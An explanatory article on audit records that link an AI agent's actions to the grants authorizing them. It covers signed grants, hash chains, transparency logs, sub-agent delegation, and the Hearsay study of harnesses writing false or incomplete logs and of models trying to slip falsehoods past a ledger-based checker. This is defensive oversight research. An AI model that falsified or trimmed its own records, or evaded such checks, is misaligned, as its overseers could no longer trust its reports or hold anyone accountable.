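# Audit records that tie an AI agent's actions to the authority behind them, and when they allow an action to be reversed

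## What is an audit record tied to a grant, and why keep one?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on other systems through tools and has some choice over what it does. Most current agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program, called the harness, that connects the model to the outside world. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a request to send an email or delete a database row, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. Each such request is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as any request mediated by a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes both looking up a calendar and wiring money.

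An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A grant is a recorded permission that specifies who may do what, on which things, within which limits and until when. An audit record tied to a grant shows what the agent did and under which grant, so that someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can check whether the grant covered the action.

People rarely give permission one action at a time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent can make hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds. The analyst has given a standing grant, which is one decision that covers many future actions. The alternative is per-action approval, where a person reviews and allows a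 specific action before it runs. Many designs combine the two. Routine calls run under the standing grant, but an unusual call sends a request to the person's own device, and the agent does other work until the person answers.

Approving each action separately makes record-keeping much simpler than relying on a standing grant, because each decision is made close to the action and concerns that same action. A standing grant may have been made weeks earlier in general terms, so somebody has to establish afterwards that it covered the particular action.

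### How an access token carries a grant

OAuth is the common standard for giving one piece of software access to a person's account on another service without sharing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that needs access to a user's calendar. The agent's software sends the user to a sign-in page on an authorization server that the calendar company runs or trusts. The user signs in and sees a list of the permissions the software wants, called scopes, such as "read calendar events". If the user agrees, the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission. The software attaches this token to every later request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scopes cover the request, and then returns the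 data. The service does not ask the user again, so an ordinary OAuth token represents a standing grant.

Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth scope such as *email.send* does not encode the task, the recipient or the permitted content, so the same token covers the message the user had in mind and a message to a stranger. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request narrower permission, with structured details of a single transaction. They think the hard part is connecting a task in ordinary language ("triage these tickets"), the agent's chain of decisions and the final call in one object that a service can enforce, rather than designing the token format.

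Where a limit is written down also matters. A user who wants an agent to buy a flight could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to stay within a budget. South and colleagues advise against this because the limit then depends on the model's reliability and resistance to attack. They recommend that the user instead authorize the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces an explicit spending limit. The limit is then part of a grant that an investigator can look up later, rather than just a sentence in a chat.

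### What the service's log leaves out

When an agent makes a call for a user, the service often logs it as it would the user's own action. South calls the result a black hole for accountability. The token identifies the user. It may come with an identifier for the client software, but these identifiers carry little information about the agent, and one registration method common among agent tools lets any program obtain one with no link to a real developer or organisation. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to trace, because they click through the same pages as the user and bypass the tokens. A log entry such as "user deleted folder, 14:02" records the event accurately, but nobody can tell from it whether the user or an agent deleted the folder, or what instruction the agent was following.

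Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, where a call passes authentication but nobody can trace it to a task a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate and passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. This is a strict measure, since a firm that can trace them in nine systems out of ten still falls in the other 72 per cent. They draw their conclusion only on the condition that the survey is representative.

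An existing partial fix is a token that carries two identities, with the user in one field and the agent in another, so that a service receiving it can log both. South recommends this in place of the current habit of letting agents pass as their users. But the two names don't by themselves show what authority the agent had. For this reason, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which bounds the authority passed to the agent. If the same user has given the same agent two grants, one for work files and one for a family album, the log shows the same two names whichever grant the agent used.

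Suppose a shop's agent refunds 180 euros to a customer at 09:14. The operator's trace, which is the running log of the agent's steps, shows the refund, the amount and the time, but not whether the agent was authorised to issue it. The administration page shows that the agent may issue refunds of up to 200 euros, but that is today's setting. Perhaps the limit was 100 euros that morning and a manager raised it at noon, or perhaps the higher limit applied only to customers of one delayed shipment. An audit record tied to a grant has to link the refund to the grant as it stood at 09:14. *Provable Authority* (2026) responds to the same need by proposing to check an agent's authority against a versioned record that also governs the organisation's human delegates.

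### Four uses

The simplest use of such a record is to settle a dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that looks up customer records, consults an outside service, then writes and sends an email in an employee's name. A day later the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential details. The company needs to know what happened, whether any rule was broken and who was responsible. With a record that ties actions to grants, the company can show that a named person had allowed the agent to send that class of data to that address, or find that nobody had. A principal can use the record to deny responsibility for an action they never authorized, and a vendor can use it against a principal who authorized an action and later regrets it.

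A second use is to find, before anyone complains, actions that went beyond a grant. A trace alone lets a reviewer pick out unusual actions, but not unauthorized ones. An agent may be allowed to delete four thousand files but not to open a particular one. To find unauthorized actions, the reviewer has to compare the trace with the grant. Even then, Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log holds.

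Sometimes the grant itself was the mistake. Someone may have shared the wrong folder, given a permission that was not theirs to give, or allowed access for a year when they meant a week. Every action under such a grant was formally in order, so a search for violations finds nothing. The principal needs a list of everything the agent did under that grant. Revoking the grant at best stops future calls and does not produce this list. Even stopping those calls may take time, because an agent can pass part of its authority to other agents. South describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved where the agents have derived narrower tokens without contacting the issuer. The search therefore has to follow the authority through every hand-over, including those to sub-agents the principal never knew about.

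The same list is the starting point for reversal, which means putting things back or making up for them. Surapani and colleagues discuss a system that records, as each step runs, which earlier steps it depended on. An operator can use the resulting graph for what they call targeted remediation, redoing or repairing the steps that rested on a mistake and leaving the rest alone. Whether anyone can undo a given action depends on things a log does not supply, such as a saved copy of the earlier state.

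### From information accountability to auditable agents

The idea predates AI agents. In *Information Accountability* (2007), Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued that debates over online privacy and copyright had focused too much on restricting access. Because information is so easily copied, they thought, systems should help people judge whether a use was appropriate and hold the user to account. The 2008 magazine version takes American credit bureaus as its model. Under a 1970 law, the bureaus may collect and analyse data almost freely, but others may use the results only for credit and employment decisions. A lender who refuses a loan must justify the refusal by citing specific data in the report, and the consumer can demand corrections. To bring this to computer networks, the article proposes "policy-aware transaction logs", in which each system records events relevant to a set of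 rules, together with a shared language for the rules and tools that reason over the logs and the rules.

That proposal concerned people and institutions who used data in their own name. An AI agent acts on someone else's authority, and work from 2023 onwards addressed the consequences. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI listed attributability among their recommended practices. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues asked for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assessed three sources of it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. These measures also threaten privacy and could concentrate power among those who hold the data, so the paper did not call for immediate adoption.

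South and colleagues started from permissions instead. Their "authenticated delegation" requires that a third party be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions. Nian and colleagues object that this covers the moment of authorization but not what follows, such as retries, fallbacks and hand-overs to sub-agents. The objection seems fair. Neither Chan's logs of an agent's conduct nor South's credentials for its authority would alone produce a record that joins the two.

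Payment systems have probably gone furthest towards this kind of record. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, the user's general instruction becomes a signed "intent mandate", which resembles a standing grant. The user's approval of a particular purchase becomes a signed "cart mandate", which resembles a per-action approval. For tasks authorized in advance, the agent may generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the intent mandate's conditions. *Provable Authority* notes that the protocol uses a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, to bind these mandates to the contents of the transaction, and that it returns receipts. Outside payments, the advice is more general. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among its foundational controls a log of the full chain of execution, with identifiers that distinguish between two running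 copies of the same agent.

### Does accountability require all this?

Nian and colleagues make the most direct argument, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with its rules and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

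Under those definitions, the thesis is nearly a tautology, since nobody can determine compliance without evidence of what happened. It is weaker if accountability means that somebody has to answer for the damage, because a company can decide in advance that a system's owner pays for whatever its agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar approach, in which responsibility attaches to roles assigned in advance and so doesn't depend entirely on identifying one decisive actor afterwards. Such a rule settles who pays even when the logs are poor, but the owner still can't tell from it whether the agent exceeded its permission or the permission was too wide, and so doesn't know what to fix.

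A more practical objection is that hardly anyone reads logs, and those who do read them after the harm is done. There is little data on how often operators check logs, but the worry is reasonable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which human agents do not do, but that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. An agent can therefore produce many records that few people read. Chan and colleagues add that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. On this view, the effort should go into blocking bad actions beforehand.

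Nian and colleagues reply that actions need to be recorded even when a system can block them. Someone may later need to find out why an action was blocked, trace one that was allowed, or learn who overrode a block and why. The same checkpoint can both block and record. Their example is Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, applies the rules and writes a signed record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes a second or more to respond. Members of the same group built Aegis, and they concede that they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system. The test therefore shows that making such records adds little delay, but not how useful they would be in a real inquiry.

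The complaint that logs go unread applies to some of the four uses more than others. A dispute gives someone a reason to read the records. Finding overreach that nobody has noticed requires a person or a program to check the records routinely, and without those checks the records achieve very little. *Information Accountability* offers another reason to keep records, which is that people mostly follow rules because they know someone may look back through the records. This applies to the people and firms that deploy agents, but nothing in the argument shows that it applies to the model.

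Blocking helps least when the grant itself is mistaken, and an audit record is useful then even though it arrives after the action. The checkpoint applies the grant as written and lets the actions through, so no one discovers the error until someone notices the results. By then the principal needs to know what else the agent did under the same permission.

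## What must the record contain to tie an action to its grant?

The office manager of an architecture firm gives an AI agent a standing grant to buy office supplies. Until 31 December, the agent may order from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and spend at most 200 euros an order and 600 euros a month. On 3 September it orders 40 boxes of printer paper from Alder at 4.50 euros a box, for a total of 180 euros. A stranger who reads the record a year later should be able to confirm that the grant covered this order.

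Several proposals for such records are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. In its standard notice, the IETF tells readers to cite them only as work in progress. Some authors work for companies that already offer software built on those authors' proposals.

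### A grant that the record can point to

An action record can point to a grant only if the grant has a fixed form, which a chat message or a page of current settings does not. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the user sign the grant before the agent starts work. The user's device signs the text with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any of the text has changed.

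Nelson, who works for the company Authproof, calls the signed grant a delegation receipt. It lists allowed and denied actions, a start and end time, and prohibitions that the operator (the company that builds and runs the agent) cannot lift later. It also contains a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent, so anyone with the current instructions can check whether the operator has changed them since the user signed.

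The receipt's identifier is a hash of its contents, so if the manager raises the order limit to 300 euros, the new receipt has a new identifier and the September order still points to the old receipt. A firm that identifies its grants by number has to record a version number with each action and keep every old version.

The firm's grant does not fit Nelson's format easily. A basic entry in the receipt's scope consists of an operation and a resource, such as "order" and "alder-shop", with no place for an amount. An implementer could put the limits in an optional metadata section, but programs that check receipts must ignore metadata they do not recognise. A program that recognised the limits would stop an order for 2,000 euros, while another would let it through. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests seem a better place for amounts because they include structured transaction details.

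### Eight fields for one order

With a numbered grant, the record of the September order could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The architecture firm; the office manager issued the grant |
| Agent instance | Purchasing agent, instance 7f3c |
| Grant and version | Grant 12, version 3 |
| Exact arguments | Alder; 40 boxes of A4 paper at 4.50 euros; total 180.00 euros; deliver to the main office |
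| Time | 3 September 2026, Berlin time: decision at 10:15:02, dispatch at 10:15:03 |
| Policy decision | Allow; supplier, order limit and end date all within the grant |
| Outcome | Alder accepted the order as number 88120 |
| Correlation identifier | Run 5521, which began with a low-stock notice |

The entry for the principal names both the firm and the manager because the manager's authority can change. Suppose the manager moves to another department in October and is no longer allowed to buy supplies. Nelson's receipt can include a hash of the manager's roles and entitlements at the time of signing, which a checker compares with a hash of the current ones. If they differ, the default setting still allows the order but flags the grant for renewal, while a stricter setting blocks the order.

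The firm may run several copies of its agent at once, so the record has to identify the one that acted. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic for platforms that host many agents for each customer, gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If the platform reused identifiers, a record from September might point to a different agent by December. An identifier doesn't show what software the agent was running, though, and the operator may replace the model halfway through the month. To record this, Nelson includes optional fields for hashes of the model's version and configuration and of the tools available to it.

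The record has to include all of the action's arguments, even those the grant does not limit. An order for 180 euros of paper from Alder, delivered to a stranger's house, would satisfy every condition the manager set. An investigator could still see from the address that something had gone wrong and that the grant should have restricted deliveries. If the arguments contain confidential details, the record can hold a hash of them instead, but then somebody has to keep the original, because an investigator cannot recover the order from the hash.

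The entry for the policy decision should state which conditions the software checked and under which version of the grant, not just that the action was allowed. Recording a click on "OK" in the agent's own window is not enough either. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that such a confirmation is not authorization by itself, and that the software must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. The record should also cover refusals.

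The outcome needs a reference that the supplier would recognise, such as its order number, which also helps if the firm later wants to cancel. The correlation identifier links the order to everything else in the same run. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes two identifiers for this purpose, a trace identifier shared by all the records in a run and another that links each record to the event that prompted it. An investigator can start from Alder's order number and follow the links back to the low-stock notice, even if the records are in different companies' systems.

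Kasselman and colleagues set a lower minimum in the July 2026 version of their draft. An audit event must record the following:

- the agent
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- later revocations or remedies, with their cause

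The list omits the grant's identifier and version, as well as the action's outcome. Elsewhere the draft requires deployments to keep enough information to reconstruct the "authorization context", which arguably implies recording the grant. But a developer who implemented only the list could produce a record that reads "order, Alder, allowed" without identifying the permission that allowed the order.

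### Why the fourth order needs a running total

The agent orders another 180 euros' worth of supplies on 10 September and again on 17 September, which brings the month's total to 540 euros. On 24 September it tries to place a fourth order for 180 euros. This order is below 200 euros, goes to a named supplier and comes before 31 December, but it would raise the month's total to 720 euros. With only the eight fields above, the record of the fourth order would look like the record of the first.

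One remedy is to add a field with the amount spent in the month before and after each order. The first record reads 0 and 180, the second 180 and 360, the third 360 and 540. Without this field, an auditor can add up all the orders under the grant, but only if no record is missing. If the second one is missing, the earlier orders appear to total 360 euros, and the fourth seems to bring the total to a harmless 540. Running totals would expose this gap, because a record that starts at 360 cannot directly follow one that ended at 180. They would not expose a missing last record, because there is no later record to compare with the ones before the gap.

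Running totals can also go wrong when two copies of the agent work at once. Suppose both read a total of 360 euros, conclude that another 180 is allowed, and place an order for that amount. Each record shows a total of 540 euros, but the firm has spent 720. An auditor can spot the mistake afterwards because two records start from the same total. To prevent it, the service that checks the policy has to reserve the 180 euros before it allows an order, and release the money if the order fails.

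A lost reply causes a similar problem. If Alder accepts an order but its reply never arrives, the harness may send the order again. Software often attaches an idempotency key to a request, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. Without one, the firm may receive 80 boxes of paper, and the firm's own total will be 180 euros too low.

The manager's words also leave some questions open. "A month" could mean a calendar month or any period of thirty days. If it means a calendar month, the grant must specify a time zone, because an order placed in London at 23:30 on 30 September falls on 1 October in Berlin. The grant must also specify whether tax, delivery and cancelled orders count towards the limit. Otherwise, two auditors with identical records could disagree about whether the agent broke the monthly limit.

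Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closest to treating permission in this way. They argue that systems should record authorization as a state that changes over time, and one of their examples is a procurement agent that manages orders over days or weeks. They propose four types of record:

- Interaction records hold prompts, approvals and refusals.
- Action records hold calls to other systems, at the point where they take effect.
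- Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom.
- Authorization transition records hold each change in what the agent may do, such as an initial grant, an extra approval, a revocation or an expiry.

An auditor can replay the transition records to find out which permissions were in force at any moment. If the manager removed Cedar from the list on 15 September, an order to Cedar on 14 September was within the grant and one on 16 September was not.

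The draft's own sample records show how such a check works. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. In another from the same run, the user adds that permission at 10:02, when the agent could previously only read. If these were records of a real run, the agent would have acted two minutes too early. The samples are only illustrations, so the order is probably an accident, but an auditor would need both timestamps to find such a violation.

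Kuehlewind and Birkholz do not list spending among their transitions. The order on 3 September leaves the grant's wording unchanged, but afterwards the agent can spend only 420 euros more that month. An implementer could write a transition record for each order, with the remaining amount falling from 600 euros to 420, 240 and then 60. Neither the minimum fields of Kasselman and colleagues nor the basic scope entries of Nelson's receipt include the remaining amount, so a firm with a monthly limit would have to add it.

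The manager may still want the fourth order to go through. Kasselman and colleagues would have the authorization server ask for approval on the manager's phone, but Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, says that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when approval is needed mid-task. He points to a newer draft in which the service that receives the request sends back a signed challenge, and the authorization server then obtains the approval and issues a token for that one transaction. Nelson's equivalent is a "micro-receipt", which covers a single action outside the original grant and must refer to that grant. In both cases, the record of the fourth order should cite the new approval and the standing grant, and state whether the 180 euros count towards the monthly total.

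### Binding the record to the exact order

A record with all these fields can still be false, because someone could change the amount afterwards or attach a genuine grant to an order it never covered. Binding lets a third party detect both. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes two records for each action. A permit, signed before the request goes out, commits to what the agent may send, and a closure record commits to what the software then sent. Munoz works for Keel API, which publishes software that issues these permits.

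The software first puts the request into a standard form, because two programs can write the same order differently. One might put the supplier before the amount and the other after it, or they might write the total as 180 and 180.0. Alder would treat these as the same order, but their hashes would be completely different. Nelson's rules for receipts, for example, require software to sort the field names alphabetically at every level, remove unnecessary spaces and write each number in its shortest exact form. The software must also store accented letters in one agreed way, because a computer can represent "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent.

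The software then hashes the standard form. SHA-256, the function Nelson uses, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing 180 to 181 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another order with the same hash as the original.

Next, the service that checked the policy must put a single signature over the hash, the grant's identifier and version, the agent's identifier, the decision and the time. If it signed the order and the grant separately, someone could later pair the order with another grant, and both signatures would still pass. It must also sign before dispatch, since afterwards it could look for a grant that fits. A dishonest signer could still put a false time in the permit, which is one reason to send a copy to an outside log. The language model should have no access to the signing key. Kasselman and colleagues apply this rule to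 all of an agent's credentials, because malicious text in the model's input could lead the model to disclose them.

After sending the order, the software hashes what it sent and puts the hash in the closure record. If the two hashes match, the firm sent the order that the service had authorized. A mismatch means something changed the order after the service authorized it. A permit without a closure record shows only that the service allowed an order, since the agent may never have placed it.

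Matching hashes alone don't prove that an order went to the authorized supplier, because Munoz's hash covers the body of the request but not the web address it goes to. If the body contains only the goods and the price, and the address alone identifies the supplier, the software could send an order authorized for Alder to a fourth company and the hashes would still match. Munoz suggests an additional signature over the whole request, but Keel's software does not yet produce one. The firm can avoid the problem by including the supplier's name in the body. The software also leaves empty the optional field that Munoz's draft provides for recording the person or organisation the agent acts for. His list of permit fields has no entry for a grant's version, but the policy identifier mentioned in the draft would do if the firm gave every version of the grant its own identifier.

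Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which protect the order while it is still moving between services. A service exchanges its general access token for a short-lived one tied to a particular transaction and details such as its amount. An attacker who finds this token in a log file cannot use it to place a larger order. But the token soon expires, and the firm may need to defend the order years later. Munoz's permit is meant to last, and a stolen access token does not invalidate it. It is much worse if someone steals the key that signs permits, because they can then forge permits for any order.

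### Passing the work to a sub-agent

The purchasing agent may hand an order to a sub-agent that specialises in Alder's website. The sub-agent needs its own grant, which should be narrower than the manager's. It might allow one order from Alder, for up to 180 euros, within the next thirty minutes. A program can compare the two grants field by field, because the sub-agent's suppliers must all be on the manager's list, its limits must be equal or lower, and its permission must not outlast 31 December.

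Munoz describes this as a comparison between a parent permit and a child permit, under rules that the permits declare in advance. The program must check the permits themselves, since matching names in the access tokens do not show that the authority became narrower. If the parent permit is unavailable, the program must report that the check failed or that it lacked the evidence. This is stricter than many access checks, but an investigator cannot trace an action back to the manager's decision through a broken chain.

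The record must keep every link when an agent delegates the work again. In Nelson's format, a sub-agent's receipt contains the identifier of the receipt above it (its parent), and the delegating agent signs a short text that joins the two. A receipt with no parent must have the user's own signature, so anyone who follows the identifiers upwards reaches the user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz require that nobody remove or reorder the earlier participants in the chain.

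A delegation record should cite the grant behind the delegated permission as well as name the two agents. In the sample delegation record by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, an agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, while the agent's own sample records mention only calendar permissions. The agent could have held the email permission under another token, but the delegation record does not cite one, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent passed on part of its authority or gave a permission it never had. In the firm's case, the delegation record should cite grant 12, version 3.

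Two grants can also each stay within a monthly limit but together exceed it. Suppose the purchasing agent gives each of two sub-agents a grant with the full monthly limit of 600 euros. Neither grant exceeds the manager's, so an auditor who compares each grant with its parent will find nothing wrong, even though the sub-agents can spend 1,200 euros between them. The purchasing agent could instead give each sub-agent 300 euros. An auditor can check this easily, but one sub-agent may run out while the other has money left. Alternatively, both can draw on a shared total, but each then has to reserve money from the same service before it orders. The delegation record should state which arrangement applies.

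Outsiders may also learn too much from a complete chain. If it accompanies the order, Alder learns who in the firm authorized the purchase and how many agents took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation and keeping the full version inside. An outside auditor then needs the firm's cooperation to trace the order back to the manager.

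### Comparing the proposals

The drafts mostly cover different parts of the record, and a firm could combine them.

| Proposal | Authors' employers | What it records | Who writes or signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Ericsson, Fraunhofer SIT | Interactions, actions, delegations and changes in authorization | The user's system, the agent and each service, for their own part |
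| Kasselman and colleagues | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta | A minimum set of audit fields | Each deployment decides |
| Munoz | Keel API | A permit before the request and a closure record after it | The service that issues the permit |
| Nelson | Authproof | The user's grant and narrower grants under it | The user, or the delegating agent for a sub-grant |

Lombardo and Nelson disagree about how much of this has to be new. Lombardo, who works at AWS and co-wrote the draft with Kasselman, thinks the industry already has most of the standards it needs and calls the problem an "assembly gap". The draft therefore describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of how existing tools for identity, permission and monitoring fit together, and defines no new protocol. Nelson replies that these tools depend on the operator having passed on the user's wishes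 faithfully. He argues that the operator controls the OAuth grant that is supposed to represent those wishes, so users need a record that they sign themselves.

Which of them is right depends on who runs the authorization server. If the service the agent calls runs the server, the agent's operator cannot rewrite the grant. But the architecture firm might rent its purchasing agent from a vendor that also runs the authorization server. The vendor would then hold the only record of what the manager allowed, and a grant signed with the manager's key would be much better evidence in a dispute. The drawback is that the manager has to keep a private key safe and read what the vendor presents for signature.

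Lombardo's view holds up well for identifying the agent and the firm, where standards already exist. The limits on an order are less settled. In the first week of September 2026, participants on the mailing list of the IETF (2026) working group on workload identity discussed how to bind an authorized call to its exact arguments and how to narrow authority along a chain of agents. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, so the minimum fields may still change. A firm that starts keeping records now would benefit from storing the full text of every order and every version of each grant. It can convert these to a later format, but it cannot add a pre-dispatch signature to an order that has already been sent.

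## Can the record be trusted if the agent's own software writes it?

The architecture firm now has three records for September, each with the grant, the order and a signature. In most systems, the harness that places the orders also writes the records. If it has a bug, or if the vendor that runs it wants to hide a mistake, it may write a false record. Hash chains, signatures and transparency logs protect a record from later changes, but they cannot correct one that was false when the harness wrote it.

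### How to seal a log of three orders

The firm's log has three entries. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September, 180 euros, grant 12 version 3 | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10 September, 180 euros, grant 12 version 3 | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | 17 September, 180 euros, grant 12 version 3 | b27c | 08d1 |

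In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. The second fingerprint is *h*₂ = *H*(*e*₂, *h*₁), where *e*₂ is the contents of the second entry and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone later changes the second order from 180 euros to 80, the entry no longer produces the fingerprint b27c, which the third entry still contains, so anyone who checks the chain can see that something has changed.

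A more thorough forger can get around this, because hashing requires no secret. Anyone who can edit the whole file can change the second order, recompute the second and third fingerprints, and leave a chain that passes every check. The firm would notice only if somebody outside had kept a copy of the last fingerprint, 08d1. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a log that was both chained and signed. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but it missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

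A signature prevents anyone without the private key from forging an entry. Someone who breaks into the firm's storage can still delete the last entry but cannot replace an entry with a different one. But whoever holds the key can rewrite all three entries and sign them again. If the harness holds the key, a valid signature shows only that the entry came from the harness.

A firm can use a transparency log to place a copy of its record with someone else. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a proposed standard that the IETF approved for software supply chains, describes the procedure. The firm would send a signed statement to a separate service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt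 later without contacting the service.

Many of these logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which keeps the proofs short. For the firm's three entries, the service hashes the first two fingerprints together, then hashes the result with the third:

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃)

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the service supplies *h*₁ and *h*₃, and the checker recomputes the root. In a log of a million entries, a proof needs about twenty hashes. Changing an entry changes the root, and anyone who kept a root covering all three entries would notice if the third disappeared. The service could still show one root to the firm and another to its auditor, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. To make this harder, some logs have independent witnesses also sign each root.

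An entry has this protection only once it reaches the log. The software in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) seals entries in batches of 100, so as many as 99 recent entries may exist only on the operator's machines. The service also doesn't check whether the entries it accepts are true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not stop issuers from being dishonest, though it lets others hold them to account. If the harness registers an order for 180 euros when it spent 1,800, the log will preserve the wrong amount. If it never registers an order, the log will have no gap where the order should be.

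### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly open-source tools for writing code. None had a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Three kept a dedicated audit log, but a reader had to trust the framework that wrote it. The other thirteen had no dedicated audit log.

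Language models did the scoring, and a model from a second vendor also found no framework with such a log. People rescored a sample, but only for other properties. The audit left out Claude Code and other products without public source code, so it does not show whether closed products keep such a log.

Dai and colleagues use a stricter criterion than Nian and colleagues, who rank logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A harness that chains and signs its own log reaches the top level. Dai and colleagues would not count the same log as tamper-evident for an outsider, because the harness wrote all of it.

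Their next test supports the stricter criterion. They had a harness with its own hash chain produce 28 deliberately false records, half with something missing and half with something added. The chain verified on all 28 because the harness computed each hash after the falsehood was already in the entry.

The researchers also tested whether a careful reader would notice that a harness had altered the record or left something out. They ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks and gave the records to language models from three vendors and to a panel of people. The models named what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but they were much worse at judging the record itself. The best model noticed only half of the alterations, and the two that most often named the fault could not tell what a harness had left out. All three also overstated how much of their evidence had independent support,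 by between 18 and 55 percentage points. A convincing account of an agent's mistake is therefore weak evidence that the record is complete.

Dai and colleagues then added a separate process, outside the harness's control, that kept its own ledger. It logged every request to the model and every reply, every process that ran in the sandbox, and every file that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and statements in the record with no counterpart in the ledger.

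The cleanest test used 84 runs with a model from a third vendor, and the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before the first run. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations. It reported nothing invented or changed in the 84 clean records. It correctly reported that 15 of them were missing tool calls, which SWE-agent, one of the harnesses, had dropped without being told to.

An earlier test on five record formats is harder to interpret. The program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. With exceptions they added after reading the records, it flagged one clean record.

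The method also did less well against an opponent that knew how it worked. When the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add falsehoods that the program would miss, 35 of 100 attempts succeeded. The researchers tightened the rule after the first round. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

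The second writer needs to monitor the environment as well as the model. In one experiment, the harness put false information in the record and gave the same information to the model, so the log of model traffic contained it too. The process log exposed the false information in all 11 runs where it occurred and flagged nothing in 14 control runs.

All of this assumes that the operator of the sandbox is honest, since an operator who can rewrite both the record and the ledger can make them agree. But the company that provides the model has its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

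The tasks took at most seven minutes each and ran in a sandbox where the second writer could watch every file. But a purchasing agent's most important effects happen at Alder, and a ledger of this kind would contain the request and Alder's reply but not what Alder shipped. It also contains no grants, so it could show that the agent ordered 40 boxes of paper but not that the office manager had allowed it.

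### Who could be the second writer?

The ledger in *Hearsay* is one of several ways to produce the record. At the firm, the record could come from the authorization server, Alder itself, a gateway between the harness and its tools, or a separate device that signs the agent's requests.

| Second writer | What it can see | What it misses | If it colludes or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, with arguments and reply | Calls that go around it | It can drop or alter entries. If it stops, the agent must either stop too or act without a record |
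| Authorization server | Who received which permission, and when | What the agent does with a general token | It can invent or backdate a grant. If it stops, the agent can work until its token expires |
| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and the result | Local actions, calls to other services, the agent's instructions | It can sign false receipts. If it issues none, its silence looks the same as no call |
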